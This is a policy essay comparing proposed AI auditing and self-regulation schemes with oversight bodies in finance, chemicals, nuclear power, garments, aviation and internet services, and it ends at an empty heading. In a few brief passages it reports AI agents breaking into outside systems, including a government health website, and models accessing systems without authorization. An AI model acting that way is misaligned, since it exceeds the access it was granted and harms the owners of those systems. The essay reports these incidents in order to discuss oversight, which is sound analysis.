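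In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body would otherwise be using government power unsupervised. A private organisation with legal power to block a model's release would face the same objection. It would need a public agency that could review its decisions within days and had staff who understood the tests.

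### How well FINRA has done

The best data on brokers' conduct come from records that FINRA itself publishes. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used them in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a disciplinary action, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but many soon found new ones elsewhere in the industry.

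These figures suggest that FINRA leaves too many offenders in the business. They can't show how many there would be without FINRA, because no comparable American market operates without such a body. The study was possible only because FINRA makes firms disclose complaints and lets the public look them up, and no AI developer has to disclose as much.

FINRA has also missed very large frauds. Its review committee reported in 2009 that between 2003 and 2005 FINRA had received credible information from at least five sources that Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit might be fraudulent. Stanford's scheme collapsed in 2009 after taking about $7 billion from investors. FINRA missed the fraud partly because staff were unsure whether the certificates counted as securities, and so whether FINRA had jurisdiction. An AI body could easily make the same mistake with an internal prototype that it had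 no clear authority to examine.

Critics of self-regulation treat such cases as evidence that a body funded by an industry will not examine it closely. Defenders reply that members' money pays for expertise and examiners that taxpayers would not fund, and that the SEC can catch what FINRA misses. The Madoff fraud weakens both arguments. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff over 16 years and never uncovered the fraud. Evidently, neither government ownership of a regulator nor the presence of a second regulator guarantees that anyone will follow up a good tip.

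For AI, the number of members may matter more than this dispute. FINRA can lose any one of its 3,000 firms and keep operating, but an AI body might depend on six developers for most of its money and nearly all of its access. FINRA's examiners can also compare a broker's trades with fairly stable rules, such as the ban on trading in a customer's account without permission. There is no equally settled rule for how much help with biology a model may give.

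### Hassabis's version and the Treasury's

Hassabis's July proposal would supply the missing consequence by creating a body whose review would eventually be required before a model could be sold in the United States. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that independent technical experts would review the models, and that the body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on test protocols for cyber and biological threats. This would give the government some control over the second link as well as the last, and the laboratories can handle classified information that a private tester can't.

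The Trump administration was considering its own version at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies would have had a say in its standards, along with banks worried about AI-assisted hacking. The plan left open who would pay and which tests developers would have to pass. The SEC was also an unusual choice because it mainly protects investors, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both still privately held. The draft executive order for a public body then failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the three developers turned to SAFA.

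### Competing private verifiers

Fathom, an American think tank, proposes a third arrangement. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as child safety, privacy and systems that people can control, and authorise several independent verification organisations (IVOs) to test whether AI systems achieve them. Each IVO would design its own tests and update them as models changed. Developers and vendors could choose which IVO to use.

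On the panel with Clare, Fathom's vice-president Shana Mansbach argued that ordinary regulation is too slow for AI and that most of the technical expertise is inside the leading laboratories. She said competition would push the IVOs to improve their tests, and she gave three reasons for companies to pay for verification. Buyers such as school superintendents could look for a seal of approval, as they do with electrical products tested by the private certifier UL. Insurers, which she said refuse to cover AI products, might cover verified ones. If a company were sued, verification would create a rebuttable presumption that it had met a heightened standard of care.

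"Rebuttable" means that the other side can still win with enough contrary evidence. If the pharmacy's chatbot had a certificate, the customer who took the overdose would have to show that the company was careless despite it. That burdens the customer, who has no logs and didn't choose the IVO. The burden may be acceptable if the certificate is hard to get, but if the IVO missed the flaw because its test had only 100 questions, the customer bears the consequences of the IVO's mistake.

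Another panellist, Hiroki Hibuka of Kyoto University, doubted that executives would pay for verification without a clear economic benefit, and suggested that governments create one by requiring verification for the systems they buy. The moderator, Gregory Allen, pointed out that aerospace suppliers need a quality certificate called AS9100 to get insurance. Either kind of requirement would create consequences for failing a private check without any fine, but only for companies that want government contracts or insurance.

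California has been the main testing ground for the idea. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom supported, would have let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Under an early version of the bill, certification would have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Critics objected to giving companies legal protection based on a certificate they had paid for, and the bill did not become law in 2025.

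Several current proposals in Congress would have independent verifiers audit developers' safety processes, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June when OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

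### Shopping for a lenient verifier

If companies choose their verifiers, they can choose the least demanding one. An IVO that fails many models will lose customers to one that fails few, and the state may not notice until something goes wrong.

A developer can get an unsafe model certified by shopping among independent verification organizations (IVOs), even if every IVO is honest. Suppose each IVO has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model because its tests miss the problem. A developer that hires one IVO then has a 20% chance of getting a certificate for that model. If it can hire three, hide the failures and publish any pass, its chance rises to 49%, and with five it rises to 67%. These figures assume that the IVOs' tests miss problems independently. If they all used the same test, extra attempts would help less. A simple remedy would be to require developers to register each verification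 with the hub or the regulator before it starts, and to put every result on record.

Registration does nothing to stop a verifier from being lenient in order to be hired again. The strongest evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution.

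The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a chatbot's behaviour. As Mansbach noted, a model may answer the same question differently each time, so a second tester would have to compare error rates instead of single answers. Even so, the result is a good argument for letting a hub assign auditors and hold the money. But random assignment would remove much of the competition that Fathom expects to make IVOs improve. One compromise would be to let developers reject an assigned verifier once, for a stated reason, and to give more assignments to verifiers whose results hold up when somebody repeats their tests.

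An auditor also needs to be independent of the company's other business. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from providing it with other services than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting work to companies they audit. It also required the lead partner on each audit to rotate every five years, gave a committee of independent directors the power to hire auditors, and created a board to inspect the auditors. An AI hub could adopt all four rules, though rotation would be difficult while so few people can do the work.

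METR took no money for its work on the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. An auditor's contract should therefore guarantee access and let the auditor choose the questions. Anthropic went some way towards this in September, when it promised outside evaluators permanent access at the level of its own employees, according to ETV Bharat. But a company that gives access voluntarily can take it back, and an evaluator will know this when writing up a bad result.

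### The White House accord

The arrangement now taking effect in the United States is closest to the first model but has no common body. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who had argued this all along, welcomed the accord.

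The accord has four layers of control, and on 3 December the companies agreed on dates for each. The table takes its wording from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* and its dates from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the company is to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
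| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that access systems without authorization. This last category would include July's break-in. Because the controls apply during training, they could also cover an internal prototype like OpenAI's.

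The order of the dates is a problem because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards for that auditor to check. Companies also write those standards themselves, so an auditor may find that a company follows its own rules perfectly and have no grounds to object that the rules are weak, unless the contract also requires an opinion on that. One advantage of hiring early is that a company could let its auditor criticise the draft standards.

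The National Law Review notes that the accord does not set qualifications for auditors, define independence, specify testing methods or require companies to publish the results. The Cato Institute sees companies' freedom to choose their auditors as a strength because it avoids the delays of government licensing. The evidence from Gujarat suggests it is a weakness. The six companies could fix this without licensing, since they have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and could start by adopting a shared definition of independence.

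The accord's bigger gap may be the parties it leaves out. Cato asks what would happen if a new frontier laboratory declined to sign. Users, civil society groups and smaller companies had no part in writing the rules, even though the rules might later bind those companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the government's new Super Intelligence Force, which negotiated the December dates, is supposed to consult consumers and public interest groups for a report due around the start of February. The companies should already have their auditors and minimum standards by then.

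### The Paris call

In November 2026 Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down to contain the damage when something goes wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose the abilities, limits and risks of their most capable models and to develop common technical standards.

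The Paris call's promises go further than the accord's in two ways. Outsiders test the models under the call, while the accord's auditors may only check a company's controls. The call's early warnings are also meant for others, whereas a finding under the accord can stay inside the company. But the American and Chinese governments did not sign the call, nor did Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both documents, so they have promised more than Google and Meta, but none of the four faces a clear penalty for breaking its promises. The call remains open to new signatories.

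### Making a voluntary promise enforceable

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nothing in it is legally binding. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, attributes this partly to the wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, so nobody could prove that a company had breached the accord. CFIUS agreements, by contrast, must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

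This criticism is right about the central sentence but a little too harsh on the whole text, which ends with a statement that each company is committed to the controls and audits. The December dates are even better, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It is harder to check whether a company has "minimum" standards, and the board committees only have to "aim" to meet, in the White House wording that CNA quotes.

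Consumer protection law can give a specific public promise legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Cato suggests that it could use this power against a developer that broke its commitments. The case would be stronger if the company had repeated the promise on its own website, since it was the White House that published the December dates. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can get an order requiring the company to keep its word, and seek fines if the company breaks that order. This would be slow, and officials appointed by the president who negotiated the accord would decide whether to bring a case.

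Courts are a second way to enforce standards. If most leading developers hire external auditors, a judge may come to treat this as ordinary care. A developer that didn't hire one would then have more trouble defending itself after an accident, even if it had never signed an agreement to do so. Investors can also sue over materially false statements once a company sells shares to the public. Neither kind of lawsuit helps until somebody has been harmed or has lost money.

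Contracts can work sooner. An airline or a bank that buys a model could require the developer to keep an independent auditor and send a summary of the findings, with a refund or cancellation if the developer fails to do so. The large companies in America's AI Deployer Council probably have enough bargaining power to get such a clause. A hub could do something similar for members with less power by putting the same promise in its membership agreement. Each developer would leave a deposit, which an outside panel could order it to forfeit if it broke the promise.

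The deposit would have to be very large. If a developer expected to earn $100 million by skipping a test and thought it had a 50% chance of being caught, only a deposit of more than $200 million would deter it. That is over three times what FINRA fined Robinhood, and few developers would volunteer that much. Smaller deposits would still be useful for duties such as filing a report on time, where a company gains little by cheating.

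A law is hard to replace for the expensive duties, and the accord allows its layers to be turned into legislation later. Australia's government already plans to legislate. On 10 November it said it would make developers of the most capable models maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". On the same day, it published a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is still no draft law, starting date or definition of which companies would be covered. The announcement also sets no limit on how the government may use what companies report, although the review recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses.

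## How multi-stakeholder bodies have performed in other fields

Other industries tried voluntary safety promises, shared inspections and multi-stakeholder boards long before AI companies did. Researchers have evaluated some of these arrangements using data on pollution, accidents and deaths. A few seem to have made an industry much safer, while others let their members look responsible without changing much.

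### Studies of many bodies

Many multi-stakeholder bodies do very little. After a United Nations summit in Johannesburg in 2002, governments, companies and civil society groups registered about 340 partnerships for sustainable development. *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) reported that more than five years later, about 38% of them had little or no measurable output. Of those with some output, about 42% were doing things not directly related to their published goals. Altogether, 211 partnerships were inactive, had no output or had strayed from their goals. Only 30% seemed to have staff, and 15% indicated a budget plan.

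Pattberg and Widerberg also list nine conditions that scholars associate with success: a good mix of partners, effective leadership, precise goals, steady funding, professional management, regular monitoring, coordination with other bodies, favourable politics and a problem that suits a partnership. The list is sensible, but it comes from a literature review, and they did not test whether partnerships that meet more of the conditions do better. They concede that most writers call leadership essential without explaining how to get it. According to a more recent article, *Make it or break it*, scholars were still criticising the limited impact of such partnerships in 2024.

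A body can also do what it promised without achieving its purpose. *Assessing the Evidence* (Brockmyer and Fox, 2015) reviewed five initiatives that encourage governments to publish information and consult citizens, using more than 300 documents and interviews with over two dozen people involved. The oldest of the five, the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, covers revenue from oil, gas and mining. Some governments had published more, but there was little evidence that this had made them more accountable. One reason may be that the information was often too technical for citizens to understand. Evidence of wider social or economic benefits was weak or missing.

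The Transparency and Accountability Initiative, the donor group that published Brockmyer and Fox's review, concluded that the links between disclosure and accountability "are still uncertain". This is a fair description, since four of the five initiatives were too young to have had long-term effects. 3ie, which assesses development research, has low confidence in the review. An AI hub could easily make the mistake Brockmyer and Fox describe, by counting the incident reports it publishes as a success when nobody has used one to change a product.

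MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) gives the harshest verdict. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, spent a decade studying 40 bodies that set international standards for companies, on subjects from palm oil to garment work. Its staff interviewed hundreds of people and analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures. They concluded that the bodies were useful for learning and building trust but had failed to protect people from abuse.

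Affected people had little power in these bodies. Only 13% of those that disclosed who sat on their governing boards included any affected people, and none gave them a majority. Most did not require unannounced inspections. Almost a third had no complaints procedure, and only 7 of the 27 that had one disclosed the outcomes of specific complaints.

MSI Integrity judged the bodies largely by their rules and records, and did not compare the people these bodies covered with similar people elsewhere. Only 5 of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on affected people in the previous five years, so for most of them the effects are unknown. This does not show that they failed. Pattberg and Widerberg call one of the 40, the Forest Stewardship Council, highly effective. But some of these bodies had had more than 20 years to collect evidence, so it is reasonable to count the lack of it against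 them.

### Conduct, harm and who joins

Reviews of these bodies often mix changes in members' conduct with reductions in harm. A body that persuades factories to install fire doors has changed their conduct, but it has reduced harm only if fewer workers are hurt. Conduct is easier to measure, and a body will usually have good figures on it long before anyone knows whether harm has fallen.

Comparing members with non-members can also mislead, because companies choose whether to join. Suppose safe chemical firms have two accidents a year per 100 plants and risky firms have six. If only the safe firms join, members will have a third of the others' accident rate even if the body does nothing. If only the risky firms join and the body cuts their rate from six to four, members will still have twice the others' accident rate, so the body will look harmful.

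Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined. They can also look for something that pushes firms to join but has no other effect on the harm. Studies of the American chemical industry have used both methods.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets for reducing pollution. Each firm also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The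 association could expel a firm but had not done so by 2000.

That year, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by the management scholars King and Lenox, compared members with the rest of the industry. King and Lenox used government data on toxic releases from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, and compared each facility with others of its size in the same line of business.

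Over that decade, the industry's toxic releases fell by nearly half. But members of the programme had started out dirtier than comparable firms, and they improved no faster. After 1990, firms outside the programme began improving more quickly, while members continued at about their old pace. In some of King and Lenox's models, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm with itself over time.

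Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, accounted more thoroughly for which firms chose to join. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates their method with Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, but it should not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases. Such pressure therefore helps separate the programme's effect from the characteristics of the firms that joined. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress.

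The same researchers found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% on the same base. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

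A likely explanation is that an explosion costs the company a good deal of money and embarrasses its competitors, while slightly higher emissions from a chimney do neither. The programme also seems to have reduced the harm that one firm's accident does to others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that this harm rose after a major crisis and fell once the chemical industry had its new institution. This was good for members, but a firm that suffers less from other firms' accidents also has less reason to help prevent them.

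From 2005, members had to have an outside organisation certify their practices, but two studies found no clear benefit. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants and reports no discernible average effect on emissions. A certifier can confirm that a firm has a plan to reduce waste without knowing whether its waste fell.

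Responsible Care still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that cut is due to the programme.

The White House accord on AI closely resembles Responsible Care after 2005, because companies write their own standards and hire auditors to check compliance. Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that such audits could leave the risk unchanged, particularly for harms that do little damage to the developer.

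### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO, like Responsible Care, is an industry body rather than a multi-stakeholder one. Its board consists mostly of chief executives of power companies. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the arrangement unusual, because the industry oversees INPO but also gave it the authority to press individual members to change. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, is the federal regulator.)

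INPO inspects plants itself. Around 2010, it sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of each team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more weeks reviewing their findings. The visiting engineers also took home ideas that helped their own plants.

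INPO rates each plant, and its members' chief executives discuss the ratings with each other in private. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success more to this kind of peer review and the involvement of top executives than to penalties or public embarrassment.

Plant owners also have money at stake. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at any plant in the country costs more than that plant's liability insurance covers, every reactor's owner may have to contribute more than $100 million per reactor. Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the NRC, writes that this made the plants "the effective insurers of each other" and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, has also considered INPO's ratings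 when setting premiums.

INPO turns to the regulator, the NRC, only as a last resort. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Some critics thought the NRC was too lax. A 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, accuses it of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly 20 years.

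The evidence for INPO's success is encouraging but not very rigorous. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, and industry officials give INPO much of the credit. But running time measures reliability, which is only a rough guide to safety, and the increase also had other causes. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that changes in the electricity market and in who owned the plants raised reactors' performance by about 10%.

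Nobody can compare members with non-members either, because nearly every company joined at once. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns were rare before INPO too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years while INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant.

### Why the chemical and nuclear results differ

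Responsible Care may look less effective than INPO partly because of how the two were studied. King and Lenox used a comparison group, which showed that Responsible Care's members had not caused the industry's improvement. A similar comparison might have made INPO look less impressive.

King and Lenox nevertheless thought the difference was real. They pointed out that far fewer companies ran nuclear plants than made chemicals, that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, and that the NRC could punish a company that ignored INPO. A chemical firm could join Responsible Care for the reputation and do nothing, because outsiders couldn't easily tell and other members had little power to make it improve.

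The companies also differed in what they were protecting, and this may be the most important difference. Chemical firms mainly shared a reputation, which a trade association can improve through advertising, while nuclear companies shared the bill for an accident, which advertising can't reduce. The disappointing results of certification after 2005 are consistent with this, since outside inspectors achieved little where neither a regulator nor an insurer acted on their findings.

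AI developers resemble nuclear companies in some ways and chemical firms in others. Only a few build the most capable models, so it would be practical for engineers from each to inspect the others. But they compete fiercely, and the United States has no AI regulator with powers like the NRC's. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Oil & Gas Journal gave three reasons INPO's model might not suit offshore drilling: drilling companies were more numerous and varied than nuclear companies, joint action by their executives could break competition law, and they would worry about exposing proprietary information. The last two apply at least as much to AI.

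Developers could copy the practice of sharing the bill for a disaster more easily than they could copy the regulator. Suppose six of them agree that whoever causes a disaster pays the first $1 billion and all six split the rest equally. A $4 billion disaster would cost the responsible developer $1.5 billion and each of the others $500 million, so each would have good reason to send capable inspectors to its rivals. Charging the first $1 billion to the responsible developer is important because if all six split the whole bill equally, that developer would pay only $667 million, and carelessness would become cheaper. The arrangement would not cover companies that refused to join, or that published open models and had little money.

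### The Bangladesh Accord

Private inspectors had often visited clothing factories before the industry's worst disasters. In 2012, a factory in Karachi, Pakistan, received a certificate under a standard owned by Social Accountability International, one of the 40 bodies in MSI Integrity's review. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which contained several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.

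The following month, clothing brands and international trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization provided a neutral chair. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their reports. Brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, and agree on terms that let factories afford them.

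Unlike most such agreements, the Accord was legally binding. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. They took two brands to arbitration in 2016, and both settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers.

When the first agreement ended in 2018, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, though many had not finished all their repairs. In *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (2023), Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared garment workers with workers in other industries and found that working conditions in the garment industry improved by about 0.8 of a standard deviation after Rana Plaza, a big change for a whole industry. But their estimate covers everything that followed the collapse, including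 a higher minimum wage and the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival inspection scheme controlled by North American retailers.

The Alliance provides some of the best evidence on one measure, safety committees that include both workers and managers. Laura Boudreau studied 84 of its factories for *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). The Alliance enforced a Bangladeshi law on these committees in a randomly chosen group of the factories. Compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no sign that the factories became less productive. Brands can evidently enforce a rule without giving unions half the votes, at least when the rule costs factories little to follow.

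The Accord probably saved lives, but this is harder to show. Bangladesh's garment industry has not had another collapse like Rana Plaza. But if such a disaster had a one-in-20 chance of happening each year, the industry would have about a 51% chance of avoiding one for 13 years even without any improvement. The Accord also protected workers only against the dangers it covered. Its inspections had not included boilers when one exploded at an Accord factory in 2017, killing 13 people.

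Self-selection is less of a problem here than in the chemical industry. The brands chose to join, but their suppliers had to let the engineers in to keep their customers. Large buyers of AI could make similar demands of developers, but they have less bargaining power. A bank that wants the most capable model has only a few suppliers, while a clothing brand can choose among hundreds of factories. The Accord's engineers could also apply settled building rules, which have few equivalents in AI.

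### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

American airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in the late 1990s to cut the death rate on commercial flights in the United States by 80% within ten years. Its members study past accidents and estimate how many each possible safety measure would have prevented and how much the measure would cost. They then agree on the best measures and adopt them voluntarily. CAST uses data its members already hold, and complements the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

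The FAA, a CAST member, reports that the death rate had fallen by 83% by about 2007. CAST wasn't responsible for all of this decline. One of its first priorities was a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into a mountain, but airlines had begun installing it before CAST recommended it, and the FAA then made it compulsory. Engines, flight simulators and collision warnings improved too. The decline is also measured from the mid-1990s, when deaths were unusually high, with two crashes in 1996 killing 340 people.

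Nobody knows what would have happened without CAST, but even a modest existing trend could explain much of the 83% drop in the death rate. If the rate would have fallen by 8% a year anyway, it would have been 57% lower after ten years, and CAST would account for only about a third of the drop. CAST's measures reached nearly the whole industry, so selection is not much of a concern, but there are also no similar American airlines to compare with.

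CAST's effect on conduct is clearer, since its members adopted most of the measures they agreed on. They had several advantages. Everyone agreed on what a crash was, investigators had already established what caused most crashes, and flight recorders supplied the evidence. Airlines also rarely compete on safety, because one airline's crash may scare passengers away from the others. AI developers agree far less on what counts as an accident, and there is no public count of how often their systems run, so any accident rate is hard to calculate.

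Good data don't help unless someone acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 times since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come too close around the same airport. Nobody had moved the helicopter route before the collision.

### The Global Network Initiative

In the early 2000s, Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist. Facing pressure from Congress over such cases, Yahoo, Google and Microsoft founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. GNI is the only technology body among the 40 that MSI Integrity studied.

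Every few years, each company chooses a GNI-accredited outside assessor to examine its policies and a selection of real cases, such as a government's request to delete a post. GNI's board, which includes companies and their critics, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to follow the principles and improving over time. The board passed all three founding companies in January 2014, all five companies it considered in 2016 and all 11 in 2020.

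When every member passes an assessment, the members may all be behaving well, or the standard may be too easy. A standard of "good-faith efforts" would be hard to fail. Companies can also withhold trade secrets and legal advice from the assessors, and the law may forbid them to mention secret government orders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in October 2013 because of these legal restrictions, after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance.

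The problem recurred in October 2016, three months after the board passed Yahoo. Reuters reported that in 2015 the company had secretly searched all its users' incoming email on behalf of American intelligence. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report was true, Yahoo probably could not have legally told its assessor about the searches.

The assessments give companies a reason to write policies and train staff, and critics can question executives in private. This affects how companies behave and may well have led them to refuse some demands, but no study has shown that fewer people were arrested or censored as a result. The first companies to join had recently had a scandal, so comparing them with others would be difficult.

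GNI's experience applies almost directly to AI, because some of the same companies are involved and national security agencies already use their models. Assessors who examine a developer's safety controls should be able to say publicly that the developer could not show them something, even if the law forbids further detail.

### The walkout over facial recognition

In February 2014, the US Commerce Department invited companies and privacy groups to agree on a voluntary code for the commercial use of facial recognition. It did not propose rules of its own. After 16 months, nine privacy and consumer advocates walked out together, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They had asked the industry to accept that a company should get people's consent in at least one extreme case, before using the technology to identify strangers on a public street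 by name. No company or trade association in the talks would agree.

The companies had little reason to compromise, because without a code they could carry on as before. The advocates had no way to obtain a strong code, though they could refuse to endorse a weak one. The remaining participants completed a set of voluntary recommendations in 2016, many of which only encouraged companies to "consider" certain issues. The walkout made it difficult to claim that privacy groups supported them.

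Illinois, meanwhile, has since 2008 required companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces, and has let individuals sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case in 2021. If a similar federal law had been likely, the companies in Washington might have preferred a compromise. An AI hub that works by consensus will face the same difficulty whenever one side is content with the status quo, so its charter should set a deadline after which a vote or a regulator decides.

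### Conditions for success

The table compares the cases on five features that could explain their results.

| Body | Sanctions | Outside inspection | Binding contract | Exposure to another member's failure | Power for affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Certification since 2005 | No | Some, mostly through reputation | None |
| INPO | Dearer insurance; the regulator can close a plant | Engineers from INPO and other companies | Partly, through insurance | Very high, through a shared bill | None |
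| Bangladesh Accord | Lost orders for factories; arbitration for brands | Independent engineers | Yes | Some, through reputation and shared suppliers | Unions had half the votes |
| CAST | None of its own; the FAA can make a measure compulsory | By the FAA | No | High, through passengers' fear | Unions of pilots and controllers, but no passengers |
| GNI | The board can fail a company but had failed none by 2020 | An assessor the company chooses | No | Little | Human rights groups speak for users |
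| Facial recognition talks | None | None | No | Little | Privacy groups, until they left |

In the three cases that seem to have done best, INPO, the Accord and CAST, an outside party could seriously penalize a company. That party was a regulator for nuclear plants and airlines, and a customer or an arbitrator in the clothing industry. AI hubs mostly lack this kind of outside backing, though large customers could provide it. Six cases can't show which feature matters most, especially since they were not chosen at random.

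The obligations in these three cases were also specific. An Accord engineer could check whether a factory had a fire door, and it was just as clear whether an airline had the terrain warning. By contrast, Responsible Care let firms choose their own targets, and GNI asks for good faith. A rule that developers must log everything their agents do outside a test environment would be easy to check, unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly.

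Affected people had no seats at INPO, yet nuclear plants appear to have become safer. Leaving them out probably did less damage there because an accident that hurts the public also ruins the plant and costs the other members money. Companies that can profit from the harm, as with facial recognition, don't have that incentive to prevent it. A hub run mainly by developers might therefore do well at stopping agents from breaking into other companies' systems, since each new break-in makes regulation of all developers more likely. The Accord is a better model for discrimination, surveillance or chatbots that keep lonely people talking, where the people at risk would need votes and a contract they could enforce.

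## How multi-stakeholder AI bodies have performed

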